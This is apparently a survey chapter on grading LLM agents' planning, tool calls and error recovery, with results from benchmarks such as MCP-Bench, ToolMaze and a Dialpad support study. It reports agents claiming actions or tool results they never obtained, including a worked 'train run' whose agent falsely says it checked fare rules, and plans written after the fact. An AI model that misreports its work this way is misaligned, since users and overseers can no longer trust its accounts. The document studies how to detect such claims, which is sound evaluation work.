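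People find it hard to decide whether an agent followed a plan. Two annotators each read 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them, for a kappa of 0.35. The program's kappa with each annotator was 0.31 and 0.34, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard. In one example run, the plan was to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, then do the same with a second pillow. The agent tried to take both pillows from an armchair at once, went to the sofa with one and came back for the other. Whether it followed the plan's order depends on whether the early attempt to take the second pillow counts.

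An adherence judge can give partial credit where the program can't. Oota and colleagues' judge splits the plan into executable steps and looks in the log for evidence that the agent completed each one. It doesn't count a mention in the agent's reasoning or the success of the whole task as evidence. Extra actions and retries don't lower the score unless they displace a planned step.

For each planning mode, they also built separate software that did enforce the mode's structure, and measured how much of the plan the agent completed before reaching the step limit. These are DeepSeek's results on SWE-bench.

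| Mode | Planned steps completed | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 29.7% | 37.2% |
| Sequential | 100% | 39.5% |
| Hierarchical | 16.3% | 44.2% |
| Search | 92.7% | 40.0% |

Hierarchical planning had the lowest adherence but fixed the most bugs. Its plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and the agent completed about two of them. Those two were presumably often enough to fix the bug. The adherence figures come from a single set of runs, but the differences between modes are too large for that to matter much.

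Judged plan quality didn't predict success either. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 both in the ordinary loop, where the agent succeeded in 48% of tasks, and in the sequential software, where it succeeded in 63%. With search, its plans averaged only 2.53, but it succeeded in 92%. Within each mode, the correlation between plan grade and task success never exceeded 0.18 and was often slightly negative. Several explanations are possible. Most grades were close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate with success. An ALFWorld agent also plans before it knows where the objects are, so success depends heavily on how it explores. The judge may also have graded the wrong qualities. Oota and colleagues checked their program against people but report no such check for the plan judge.

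Search could also try up to four plans, an advantage unrelated to the quality of any one plan. To test how much repeated attempts helped, they ran the agent three times without a plan and had a judge pick the best run. This raised its success from 44% to 53%, still far below search's 92%. Hierarchical plans, which got no repeated attempts, reached 84%. Merely giving the agent its plan as text changed success little, from 44% to 48% on ALFWorld and from 38.4% to 36.0% on SWE-bench.

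In this study, Gemma judged the DeepSeek and Qwen runs and DeepSeek judged Gemma's, so no model graded its own plans. One judge may be stricter than the other, so Oota and colleagues don't pool the two sets of grades, and readers can't use them to rank Gemma's plans against the other models' plans.

### Giving an agent a good plan

Another way to separate planning from execution is to give the agent a plan and see what it does with it. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) did this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* with 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had already marked the points that a successful run must pass. GPT-5-nano turned these points into plans averaging three steps, which the researchers corrected by hand.

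GPT-5-nano also wrote its own plans, some in plain language and some in PDDL, a formal planning language that specifies what each action requires and changes. A judge then matched these plans with the human plans. In the table, the first four rows are percentages of the human steps, and the last row is a percentage of the agent's steps.

| | Plain language | After replanning | PDDL | After replanning |
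|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched by one step | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Partly matched | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Split into several steps | 29.5 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Missing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The agent's first plans rarely left anything out. They differed from the human plans mostly by being more detailed, which isn't always a fault. Of the steps the agent split up, 68% in plain language and 73% in PDDL were ones it could carry out only in pieces. A grade based on resemblance to a human plan would have counted these splits as deviations.

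With the human plans, GPT-5-nano completed every step in only 38.5% of cases and succeeded in 36.4% of tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and when it went directly to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. This is convincing for the models they tested, but those were small, inexpensive models from 2025, and execution may not be the main bottleneck for current agents. GPT-5-nano also judged all the runs, including its own, which scored higher than those of Claude Haiku 4.5 (29.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (17.3%) with the same human plans. The researchers agreed with 43 of 50 of its final verdicts, which supports the overall findings but doesn't establish whether it favoured its own runs.

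When a step kept failing, the agent could replan once, either continuing from its last success or starting over. The new plans mostly resembled the human plans less, but the agent completed more of their steps and succeeded in more tasks. By then it had seen the pages and could plan around what was on them. The increase in missing PDDL steps may also be less serious than it looks. When replanning, an agent that keeps its old plan is prompted to list only the remaining steps, so comparing its new plan with the full human plan could count finished steps as missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share of missing steps didn't rise in plain-language plans.

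Replanning also gives the agent another attempt, which may account for some of the improvement. In Oota and colleagues' study, DeepSeek without a plan solved 45.5% of WebArena tasks in one attempt and 59.4% in at least one of three. A fair test of replanning would compare it with letting the agent retry its old plan.

### Missing, late and vague plans

Some agents never state a plan. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, describe step-by-step agents that choose one action, read the new page and choose again. In their experiments, such an agent stayed closer to the routes that people took than an agent that planned everything first, so the lack of a written plan does not prove that an agent is working aimlessly. It is better to record that there was no plan to grade than to give a zero for plan quality, which would penalise a different way of working.

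The judge must not reconstruct a plan from the agent's actions, because the actions would then match it perfectly. The prompt in the declared-plan study therefore lets the judge look for a plan in the agent's opening reasoning but forbids it from using the execution to fill in missing steps. If the judge finds no plan, it must answer "I cannot find a plan".

A plan written after the fact causes the same problem. An agent that books a ticket and then writes "Plan: book the ticket" is describing work it has already done, so an evaluator should count a plan only for the steps that come after it in the log. Sequential planning can come close to this without any intent to mislead, because the agent keeps updating the plan to fit the results, and perfect adherence to such a plan provides almost no information. On ALFWorld, all three models completed 100% of their sequential plans, but DeepSeek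 succeeded in only 63% of the tasks.

Vague plans are harder to catch. If the plan for the train task were "look into the options and take care of the booking", almost any run would follow it. A detailed plan gives the agent more ways to fail, so an adherence grade on its own rewards agents for committing to as little as possible. The program in the declared-plan study leaves out steps it can't link to an action, so a plan with one concrete step and five vague ones could pass on a single match. An evaluator can guard against this by asking, before reading the run, what the agent would have to do to violate each step. If nothing would violate a step, it can't support an adherence grade, and its vagueness should lower the quality grade instead. Reporting the number of checkable steps beside the adherence score would make the problem visible.

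### Sensible departures

Developers often write the plan themselves and put it in the agent's instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent, most of them with some version of a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They score compliance without a judge:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

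$PPC$ is the share of planned phases that occur in the run, and $POC$ is the share that first occur in the right relative order. $PPF$ is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own. One run, whose patch failed, went straight from finding the code to patching it and then stopped. It covered half the planned phases and added none, so $PPC$ and $POC$ are both 0.5, $PPF$ is 1 and the total is about 0.63.

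This measure avoids much of the disagreement about free-form plans. Two people and the program sorted 320 actions into the four phases and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). But the measure penalizes every departure from the plan, including sensible ones. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug and seemed to adapt its approach to the difficulty of the problem.

On average, agents fixed more bugs when they followed the standard plan. Easy bugs may make it easier both to follow the plan and to succeed, but success also fell when the researchers removed the plan. Giving agents a poor plan was worse than giving them none. Even adding reasonable phases near the start could lower success when they didn't fit the model's usual way of working. High adherence is therefore a good sign only if the plan suits both the task and the agent.

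In the declared-plan study, as in Agent GPA, the adherence judge checks actions taken after an explicit revision against the new plan. An agent that departs from its plan without recording the change loses points, even if the change was wise. This is defensible for an adherence grade, since anyone supervising the agent would have expected it to follow the old plan. Whether the revision was good needs a separate grade.

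### The plan of the train run

The agent in the train run started with the good plan from the first table, which deserves a 3 on the 0–3 scale of the declared-plan study. The plan covers the request, uses tools that exist and checks the fare rules before spending money. A strict judge might give it a 2 because it doesn't mention choosing by price or arrival time, although the request already contains those conditions. The timeouts don't affect the grade. The refund marks in the search results don't affect it either, unless the tool's description had told the agent to expect them.

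The adherence grade depends on which plan the agent is graded against. The agent completed three of the four steps in its first plan and attempted the other, which would earn a 2. But in step 5 it explicitly replaced the fare-rules check with the refund marks, and it then carried out the rest of the revised plan, so it gets a 3 under the rule for explicit revisions. If the log didn't include the agent's reasoning, the same actions would get a 2. A phase-based measure like the one for coding agents would give full marks either way, because the two failed calls count as an attempt to confirm the fare rules.

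## Grading tool selection and tool calls

Evaluators grade tool use one call at a time, unlike planning. A call can go wrong in several unrelated ways, some of which a program can detect without a judge.

| Question | What a program can check | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Was a tool needed? | Whether the agent called one, on tasks with a known answer to this question | Whether the agent could safely have answered without one |
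| Was it the right tool? | Whether the tool exists and the agent may use it | Whether another tool would have suited the subtask better |
| Were the arguments well-formed? | Required fields, data types and permitted values | Nothing |
| Did the arguments mean the right thing? | Values stated in the request or an earlier result | Values the agent had to infer |
| Were the preconditions met? | Whether a required call, such as an identity check, came first | Whether the customer really agreed to the change |
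| Did the agent read the result correctly? | Copied numbers, dates and identifiers | Summaries and conclusions |
| Was the call redundant? | Whether it repeats an earlier call | Whether the repeat had a purpose |

Agent GPA divides these questions between two judges, one for the choice of tool and one for the arguments and results.

A benchmark can properly test whether an agent knows when to call a tool only if some of its tasks need no tool. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has 1,000 tasks, including 250 that need no tool, and records whether the agent calls one anyway. On the other 750, it distinguishes agents that skip the tool from those that ignore its result or make up information. A rule-based program and two model judges label each run, and the majority label is used.

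Programs and judges both make mistakes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four families of tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Some programs rejected valid results because the agent had taken an unexpected route, and some judges gave credit for work the agent hadn't finished. On LiveMCPBench, which uses a judge, 23 evaluations of the same set-up gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

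In their benchmark, Vaghasiya and colleagues run program checks first and use a judge only for matters such as whether a confirmation message was adequate. The judge can't overturn a failed check, so a fluent message gets no credit if the booking doesn't exist. They report 95.5% agreement with experts.

### Well-formed arguments with the wrong value

A program can easily check that a tool call's argument is a date, but it is harder to check that it is the right date. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on this and found that they often rejected correct values. In one example, an agent looked up a rental car using the correct vehicle ID from an earlier search. The ID appeared at character 2,946 of the search result, but the judges saw only the first 1,000 characters, and all four judges in the example rejected the ID.

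This was common on ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. When the shortened log no longer contained the source of a correct value, the judges' acceptance rate was 56 to 81 points lower than when the value was visible. Missing text can't be the only cause, because acceptance rates for correct default values were also 14 to 51 points lower than for visible values on another benchmark, where nothing was missing and the tool's description stated the defaults.

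The judges seemed to check for a matching value instead of working out what the value should be. When Ma and colleagues moved the right value out of view and left a wrong one in view, the judges ranked the wrong one higher in 60% to 73% of comparisons.

Their remedy is to have a second model read the full log, without seeing the agent's value, and write the judge a note on what the value should be and why. On ComplexFuncBench, this raised the chance that a 27-billion-parameter judge would score a correct value above a wrong one from 79% to 95%. Giving that judge the full log without the note raised it only to 85%.

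A wrong note misleads the judge just as much. When Ma and colleagues put a wrong value into the notes, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the three benchmarks. They did not test general-purpose frontier models as judges, and those models may be better at deriving a value themselves.

### MCP-Bench

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) grades agents on 104 tasks using program checks and a judge. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. The agent can use 250 tools on 28 servers for work such as planning a camping trip or collecting medical research. The requests don't name the tools to use, and each task comes with ten irrelevant servers, so choosing the right tool is part of the test.

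The program calculates three rates:

$$R_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|E_{\text{exists}}|}{|E|} \qquad C_{\text{schema}} = \frac{|E_{\text{format}}|}{|E_{\text{exists}}|} \qquad R_{\text{success}} = \frac{|E_{\text{ran}}|}{|E|}$$

$E$ is the set of all calls in the run, and $E_{\text{exists}}$ contains the calls to tools that exist. $E_{\text{format}}$ contains the calls in $E_{\text{exists}}$ whose arguments have the required format, and $E_{\text{ran}}$ contains the calls that ran without an error. The train run has five calls, all to real tools and presumably all well-formed, so the first two rates are 1. The third is 3/5 because the operator's system timed out twice. Those timeouts are hardly the agent's fault, so graders need to check the error messages before blaming the agent for a low success rate.

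The judge, o4-mini, then gives six sub-scores from 1 to 10. Two are for the task (fulfilment and grounding in tool results), two for tool use (appropriateness of the tools and accuracy of the parameters) and two for planning (handling of dependencies, and efficiency). The scores are anchored to percentages, so a 9 or 10 for parameter accuracy means that 90–100% of calls had perfect arguments.

The prompt requires the judge to be extremely strict about what counts as perfect, so a part of a task with one redundant call counts as 0% perfect. It also sets 4 to 6 as the expected score for most runs, which could pull scores towards the middle whatever the log contains. Its worked examples are inconsistent, because 16 correct tool choices out of 20 get an 8 but one error in five steps gets a 7, although both have a 20% defect rate.

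Percentages also don't reflect how serious an error is. If one of an agent's 20 calls sends a refund to the wrong customer, its defect rate is 5% and it scores a 9.

A judge's grades may depend on the order of the criteria in the prompt. Wang, Chang and colleagues therefore run the judge five times, shuffling the criteria but keeping their wording the same, and average the scores. To test this, they had three judge models grade task completion on 50 tasks. The spread between the judges' scores fell from 16.8% of the mean score to 15.1%. Three people also reviewed the grades, and their rating of how much they agreed with them rose from 1.24 to 1.43 out of 2.

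The test introduced shuffling and averaging together, so it can't show which of them helped. Averaging five passes in a fixed order would have separated their effects. If the differences between judges had been purely random, averaging five passes would have cut the spread by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, to about 7.5%. The actual drop was much smaller, which suggests that the judges differed mostly in their standards, and shuffling can't correct that.

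Twenty models took the test. The table shows ten of them, with the judge's scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Well-formed arguments | Tool appropriateness | Parameter accuracy | Overall score | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 0.767 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 78.9 |
| o3 | 99.9% | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.8% | 0.691 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 43.0 |
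| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% | 0.717 | 0.670 | 0.690 | 37.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 0.689 | 0.671 | 0.681 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.3% | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.678 | 16.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.1% | 0.631 | 0.623 | 0.629 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.627 | 0.587 | 0.595 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 0.583 | 0.525 | 0.558 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 0.352 | 0.310 | 0.428 | 155.6 |

Even in 2025, the better models almost never got the format wrong, so most of the differences between them come from the judge's scores. The overall score makes weak models look better than the judge's scores do. The published figures fit an unweighted average of four parts, one of which is the score from checks run by a program, and those checks contribute more than half of Llama 3.1 8B's overall score of 0.428.

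The efficiency sub-score seems to be a poor indicator of how many calls an agent makes. GPT-5 made nearly five times as many as Qwen3 235B, but their efficiency scores were almost the same (0.339 and 0.355). Many of GPT-5's extra calls may have been useful, since its answers were much better grounded in tool results.

### Matching against expected calls

*MCPEval* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's tool calls with those in GPT-4.1's successful runs on the same model-written tasks. A program checks whether the tool names, parameters and order of calls match, under a strict and a more flexible standard. Separately, a judge grades the trajectory and the completeness of the result from 0 to 1.

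The two methods ranked models differently across 676 tasks. On strict matching, o3 averaged 65.2% and came sixth of ten, behind GPT-4o at 80.2%. But the judge gave o3 the highest completion grade, 94.9%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-4o. Liu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the matching scores partly measure how closely a model resembles GPT-4.1, and they consider the judge more objective.

That may be right for o3, but in other cases the judge gave the lower score. On finance tasks, o4-mini matched 79% of the expected calls, while the judge gave it about 37% for both trajectory and completion. The model may have made the right calls and then used the results badly, or the judge may have been wrong, and finding out would require reading those runs.

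Matching is safest for values with only one correct answer, such as the order number in a request to cancel order 1182.

### Checking claims against calls

If an agent says that it has emailed an itinerary, the log should contain a successful call to the email tool. The check has four steps:

1. Collect the agent's statements about what it has done.
2. Work out which tools could have done each thing.
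3. Look for a successful call to one of those tools before the statement.
4. Compare the details of the statement with the call's arguments and result.

A program can do the third step alone, but the first step usually needs a judge because agents can describe the same action in many ways. Any rubric that caps the grade for invented tool use depends on this check.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the communications company Dialpad, uses a judge prompted to flag any agent that claims a real-world action without an earlier successful tool call. The judge allows an agent with no transfer tool to announce a transfer to a human colleague without a call. It treats a call that visibly fails as a tool-use error instead of an invented action.

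The study uses 500 scenarios based on workflows from real support calls, with simulated customers and tools. A program first checks whether the agent called every required tool, whether it tried a tool it didn't have and failed to recover, and whether the conversation reached an end. The judge receives these findings along with the conversation, so it doesn't have to count calls, but a reported failure may also lead it to lower its other scores.

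The judge classifies the outcome and then grades five things from 1 to 5: workflow adherence, tool-use correctness, compliance with guardrails, communication and efficiency. A conversation passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- The agent completed the task, correctly transferred the customer or correctly said that the request was out of scope.
- Workflow adherence and guardrail compliance are both at least 4.
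- The judge found no invented action.
- The program found no serious failure.

Five judges graded 17 models. The table shows nine of them.

| Model | Passed program checks | Passed by judges, mean | Strictest to most lenient judge | Tool-use correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 45.0% | 33.8–58.6% | 3.65 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 90.0% | 38.0% | 26.8–52.0% | 3.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 35.9% | 25.0–50.6% | 3.56 |
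| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.6% | 33.1% | 22.6–49.0% | 2.95 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 25.0% | 13.0–35.6% | 3.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79.8% | 21.6% | 14.6–31.2% | 3.09 |
| Ministral 8B | 86.8% | 10.8% | 6.6–17.0% | 2.64 |
| GPT-5 nano | 79.8% | 7.6% | 2.2–13.4% | 2.14 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.0% | 2.5% | 1.2–4.0% | 2.25 |

Ministral 8B did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the program checks, but the judges passed it less than a third as often. The program checks whether the agent called the required tools, but not whether it used sensible arguments or followed the company's procedure.

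The judges ranked the models in much the same order but disagreed about how many conversations should pass. Their average kappa on pass or fail was 0.52. Laskar and colleagues had no human grades, so they can't say whether the strict or the lenient judges were right.

Tool-use correctness isn't one of the conditions for passing. Gemini 3 Flash scored lower on it than Qwen3.5 9B but passed much more often. A conversation with a wrong argument fails only if the error affects one of the passing conditions, so a team that cares about individual calls should look at the tool-use grade separately.

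### How one wrong argument spreads

Gurram (2026) measured the damage from a single bad call by changing one argument and comparing the results with unchanged runs. The paper, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, revises work first released as AgentProp-Bench. The benchmark's tools simulate weather, calendar, medical and shopping services, so a program can work out what each tool should have returned. The program checks the tools, the parameters, the final state and the values in the answer.

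In each changed run, the software replaced one argument of the first call after the agent wrote it. For example, if the agent asked for the weather in London, the tool might receive Manchester instead. The call still had a valid format, so it ran normally and returned a plausible result. The table shows the share of wrong runs among 1,085 pairs from seven models, according to the program and to a vote of three model judges.

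| Runs | Grader | Unchanged | One wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Program | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| All pairs | Three judges | 67.2% | 69.7% |
| Pairs in which the changed run had no invalid calls | Program | 26.3% | 71.0% |
| Pairs in which the changed run had no invalid calls | Three judges | 80.1% | 89.6% |

One wrong argument raised the error rate by 22 points according to the program, but by only 2.5 points according to the judges. The judges hadn't read the logs and compared the final answer with a reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't contain the correct temperature. An answer with another city's weather could look as good to them as the right one.

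Of 516 tasks that agents got right in the unchanged runs, 286 went wrong with the changed argument. In 157 of these 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right value, and in 135 of those 157, its answer also contained values that the correct results didn't support. The change had little apparent effect on two models, only because they rarely completed a valid call and so had few tool results that could mislead them. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 changed runs.

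An earlier version of the study estimated a chance of about 0.62 that a wrong argument would lead to a wrong answer. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because its method didn't measure how errors spread. The new figures come from older models and from software that didn't show agents the format of the arguments, so current agents may do better.

Mistakes are hard to count when one affects later calls. If an agent uses the wrong city once and then makes nine sensible calls based on the result, a grader could count one error or ten. A proportional scale like MCP-Bench's would give a 9 for one error and almost nothing for ten, so the rubric has to specify how to count them. The log should also record both the arguments the agent wrote and those the tool received. Otherwise, if the software substitutes an argument, a judge would blame the agent for the change.

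Gurram's results also show how much a judge's reliability depends on its instructions. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with the majority of three human annotators on 100 runs ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.72. The annotators agreed closely with each other (0.88), but they had seen the same vague references as the judges. They disagreed with the program on 18 runs. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these, and the other two were unclear.

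In 360 of 945 tasks, the program's stored list of expected calls contradicted the user's request, so Gurram rebuilt the lists from the requests. With the original lists, the measured accuracy of the unchanged runs would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%.

Some agents reported tool results without running any tool. A simple rule flagged this in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. A model judge confirmed about 96% of the flagged runs, but the rule missed about a third of the cases the judge found. The software was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model ran no tool, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before making the call. A high rate of invented results can therefore be a reason to fix the software as well as the model.

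### The calls of the train run

Most of the calls in the train run are easy to grade. The agent needed every tool it used, and a program can confirm that it booked the cheapest refundable train in the search results and sent the email to the right address. A judge has to decide whether it should have booked without the fare rules.

The claims check flags the false statement in step 8 because neither call to the fare-rules tool succeeded. A program can run this check once someone has linked the statement to that tool.

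The wording of the Dialpad prompt could still lead a judge to miss it. The prompt limits the flag to claims of completed real-world effects, such as a booking or a cancellation, and a judge might not count a rule lookup as one. The judge might also see the timeouts and apply the exception for failed calls, although that exception excuses only the failed call, not a later claim that it succeeded. An evaluator can prevent both mistakes by stating in the prompt that claims about lookups count too.

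The repeated call in step 4 could be graded either way, because MCP-Bench's definition of perfect work forbids repeated calls but also requires graceful recovery from any failure. If the judge counts this retry after a timeout as redundant, one of five calls is defective and the efficiency score is 7 or 8.

Timeouts are often temporary, so one retry of a harmless lookup seems reasonable. A retry would be harder to defend if the error had been a nonexistent train number, since the same request would fail again. Repeating a timed-out booking could be worse, because the first attempt might have gone through and the user could end up with two tickets.

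*AgentProcessBench* (2026) has a neutral label for exploratory steps that neither help nor harm. That label would suit step 4, but the judges tested on the benchmark tended to give positive labels and had trouble telling neutral steps from errors. The judge would have less to guess if the rubric set out how many retries are acceptable after each type of error.

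## Grading plan revision after errors and changed requests

After the fare-rules tool timed out a second time in the train run, the agent stopped calling it and relied on the refund marks instead. Tool-use grading counts this as two failed calls followed by a booking. To grade the decision to switch, an evaluator has to divide it into parts, because the log contains different evidence for each.

| Part | Question | Evidence in the log |
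|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What made the old plan unsuitable? | An error message, an odd tool result or a new message from the user |
| Diagnosis | What did the agent think had gone wrong? | The agent's visible reasoning, if the log includes it |
| New plan | What did the agent change, and what did it keep? | A rewritten plan, or later calls that differ from the planned ones |
| Result | Did the change work? | Later tool results and the final state |

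An agent can diagnose an error correctly and still respond to it badly. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recognised that a date-conversion tool was returning corrupt data, but carried on to the next tool anyway. A single grade for recovery would hide its correct diagnosis.

The trigger for a revision is easy to find when a tool returns an error, but a wrong result in the right format leaves no error in the log. A reaction to an error may also not come from the agent. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some agent software handles failures itself; one Google plug-in, for example, retries a failed tool up to three times. If such a plug-in had made the second call in the train run, that call would not count for or against the agent. The log should record whether the model or the surrounding software started each retry.

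Different diagnoses can lead to the same next call, so when the log contains no reasoning, leaving the diagnosis ungraded is safer than having the judge guess it from the action.

### Revising or retrying

A program can distinguish many revisions from blind retries by looking at the call after each error. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, calculates

$$\text{recovery quality} = \frac{n_{\text{modified}} + n_{\text{switched}}}{n_{\text{errors}}}$$

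where $n_{\text{modified}}$ counts the errors after which the agent changed the arguments of the failed call, and $n_{\text{switched}}$ counts those after which it used a different tool. Repeating the identical call or giving up earns nothing. The agent in the train run repeated its call after the first timeout and moved on to the booking tool after the second, so it scores 1/2. An agent that had simply forgotten about the fare rules would get the same score, because the formula doesn't check whether the new call addresses the problem.

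*SciAgentGym* (2026) tests agents on scientific tasks. Across 6,617 errors, it measures separately whether the agent reacts at all, refines its tool-call arguments, switches approach or escapes from a loop of identical calls. Weaker models often got stuck in loops. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 tool calls per task and answered 23.4% of tasks correctly, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and answered 41.3% correctly.

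These measures work only if an error came first. An agent that calls the same tool several times with different arguments may be paging through a long list or looking up several customers. *EmailBench* (2026) counts such sequences in failed runs but treats the count as a measure of repetition, because the pattern alone doesn't show that anything went wrong or that the agent noticed.

A retry needs more justification when the first attempt may have gone through, as with a timed-out booking. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry only if the agent has proof that the first attempt did not run, or if the service guarantees that it will carry out repeated requests with the same key only once. It replays each decision in every hidden situation that fits what the agent saw, including those where the action had already happened and those where it hadn't. An agent that retries without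 grounds therefore gets no credit if it happens to cause no duplicate.

The wording of such a test can change the result. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when an extra key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when that key was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

When there is no such guarantee, the agent can check what happened before trying again. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried without checking often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Software that checked the state of the external system before allowing a retry prevented many of these duplicates, and task success stayed high. A judge grading a repeated booking should therefore check whether the agent looked up the first booking before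 making the second attempt.

### Faults with known solutions

If the evaluator knows every good way to recover, no judge is necessary. Zhu and colleagues built the ToolMaze benchmark on this principle. It has 400 base tasks that combine 270 simulated tools, and software lists all the valid sequences of calls before any agent starts. A quarter of the tasks have only one valid sequence, while the rest allow substitutes for one or more steps, in increasingly complex arrangements.

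Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 instances. An explicit fault returns an error message, while an implicit one returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative price or the weather for another city. A transient fault affects only the first call, and a permanent one affects every call to that tool. If several tools could do the job, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first and the others work normally, so an agent can't avoid the fault by happening to pick a working tool.

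The recovery rate includes only runs in which the agent encountered the fault:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{runs with the fault in which the agent recovered}}{\text{runs in which the agent encountered the fault}}$$

To recover, the agent must retry after a transient fault and take another route after a permanent one. If no other route exists, it must stop and report the problem.

Recovery cost measures wasted calls. For a successful run it is

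$$C = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}$$

where $c$ is the number of calls the agent made after the first faulty response and $c^*$ is the smallest number that would have completed the task. A failed run costs 1.

Suppose the fare-rules tool in the train run was permanently broken. After the first timeout, the agent needed only to book the ticket and send the email, so $c^* = 2$. It first tried the fare-rules tool again, so it made three calls ($c = 3$). The share of unnecessary calls is $1 - 2/3$, or 1/3.

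This penalizes the agent for a retry that was reasonable at the time. ToolMaze largely avoids the problem because its permanent faults come with messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed", while a gateway timeout is always transient. The calculation also assumes that relying on the refund marks is one of the listed routes. If it weren't and no other route existed, the agent should have stopped, and its booking would count as a failure with a cost of 1.

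The table shows nine models' average recovery rates on the test when the prompt warned that tools might fail or return unexpected data. All nine models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

| Fault | Correct response | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | Retry | 81.4% |
| Explicit, permanent | Take another route or stop | 38.1% |
| Implicit, transient | Notice the wrong result and retry | 27.7% |
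| Implicit, permanent | Notice it, then take another route or stop | 17.6% |

On average, agents' recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. The gap was smaller for permanent faults, partly because agents rarely recovered even when those faults were explicit.

The agents could have noticed more of the wrong results than they did. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks with an implicit transient fault under the ordinary prompt, and 43.25% when the prompt warned of possible failures. An evaluator should therefore report whether the prompt included such a warning. The prompt used to generate ToolMaze's wrong results also required errors that common sense could detect. A plausible but wrong train fare would presumably be harder to catch, and it would be unfair to mark an agent down for missing an error it could not check.

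Agents were much better at finding a substitute than at stopping. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from 68% of explicit permanent faults on tasks with a direct substitute for the failed tool, but from only 14% on tasks with a single route. Adding the warning, which also told agents to stop and report any step they couldn't complete, raised the single-route figure to 45%. A rubric that rewards persistence could make this weakness worse by penalizing agents that stop when they should.

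Zhu and colleagues also found that, across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in success on fault-free tasks but only 4.88 points in recovery. They conclude that recovery is a distinct ability that scaling does little to improve. The evidence is thin because the models come from four developers. The three Qwen models range from 27 to 397 billion parameters, yet each completed about 42% of the fault-free tasks under the ordinary prompt, so the apparent effect of size on success must come largely from differences between developers.

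Zhu and colleagues average recovery cost over all runs and count a run as zero if the agent never reached the fault, so an agent that breaks down early can appear to have a low recovery cost. On tasks with a direct substitute and an explicit permanent fault, the published average was 0.24 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.28 for GLM-5.1. But GLM recovered more often (69% against 57%) and completed 67 of the 100 tasks, compared with Qwen's 39. The published percentages imply that Qwen reached the fault in 60 runs and GLM in 94. Averaging over only those runs gives 0.40 for Qwen and 0.30 for GLM, which reverses their order.

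### Grading the diagnosis and the new plan

ToolMaze's measures don't show why an agent failed to recover. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) grades the diagnosis and the new plan directly. Its benchmark gives the agent the latest tool results and a partly executed plan in which some steps can run in parallel. The agent must write an updated plan and an explanation of up to 500 words, so its diagnosis is visible in every case, which an ordinary log does not guarantee.

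The benchmark has 10,626 instances and 14 types of error, including a missing argument, an empty result, a timeout, a redundant call and a step that starts before the one it depends on. About a quarter of the instances come from real runs, and Guan and colleagues made the rest by inserting errors into correct runs. Level 1 covers errors that occurred in the latest round, and Level 2 covers errors that have spread or accumulated over several rounds.

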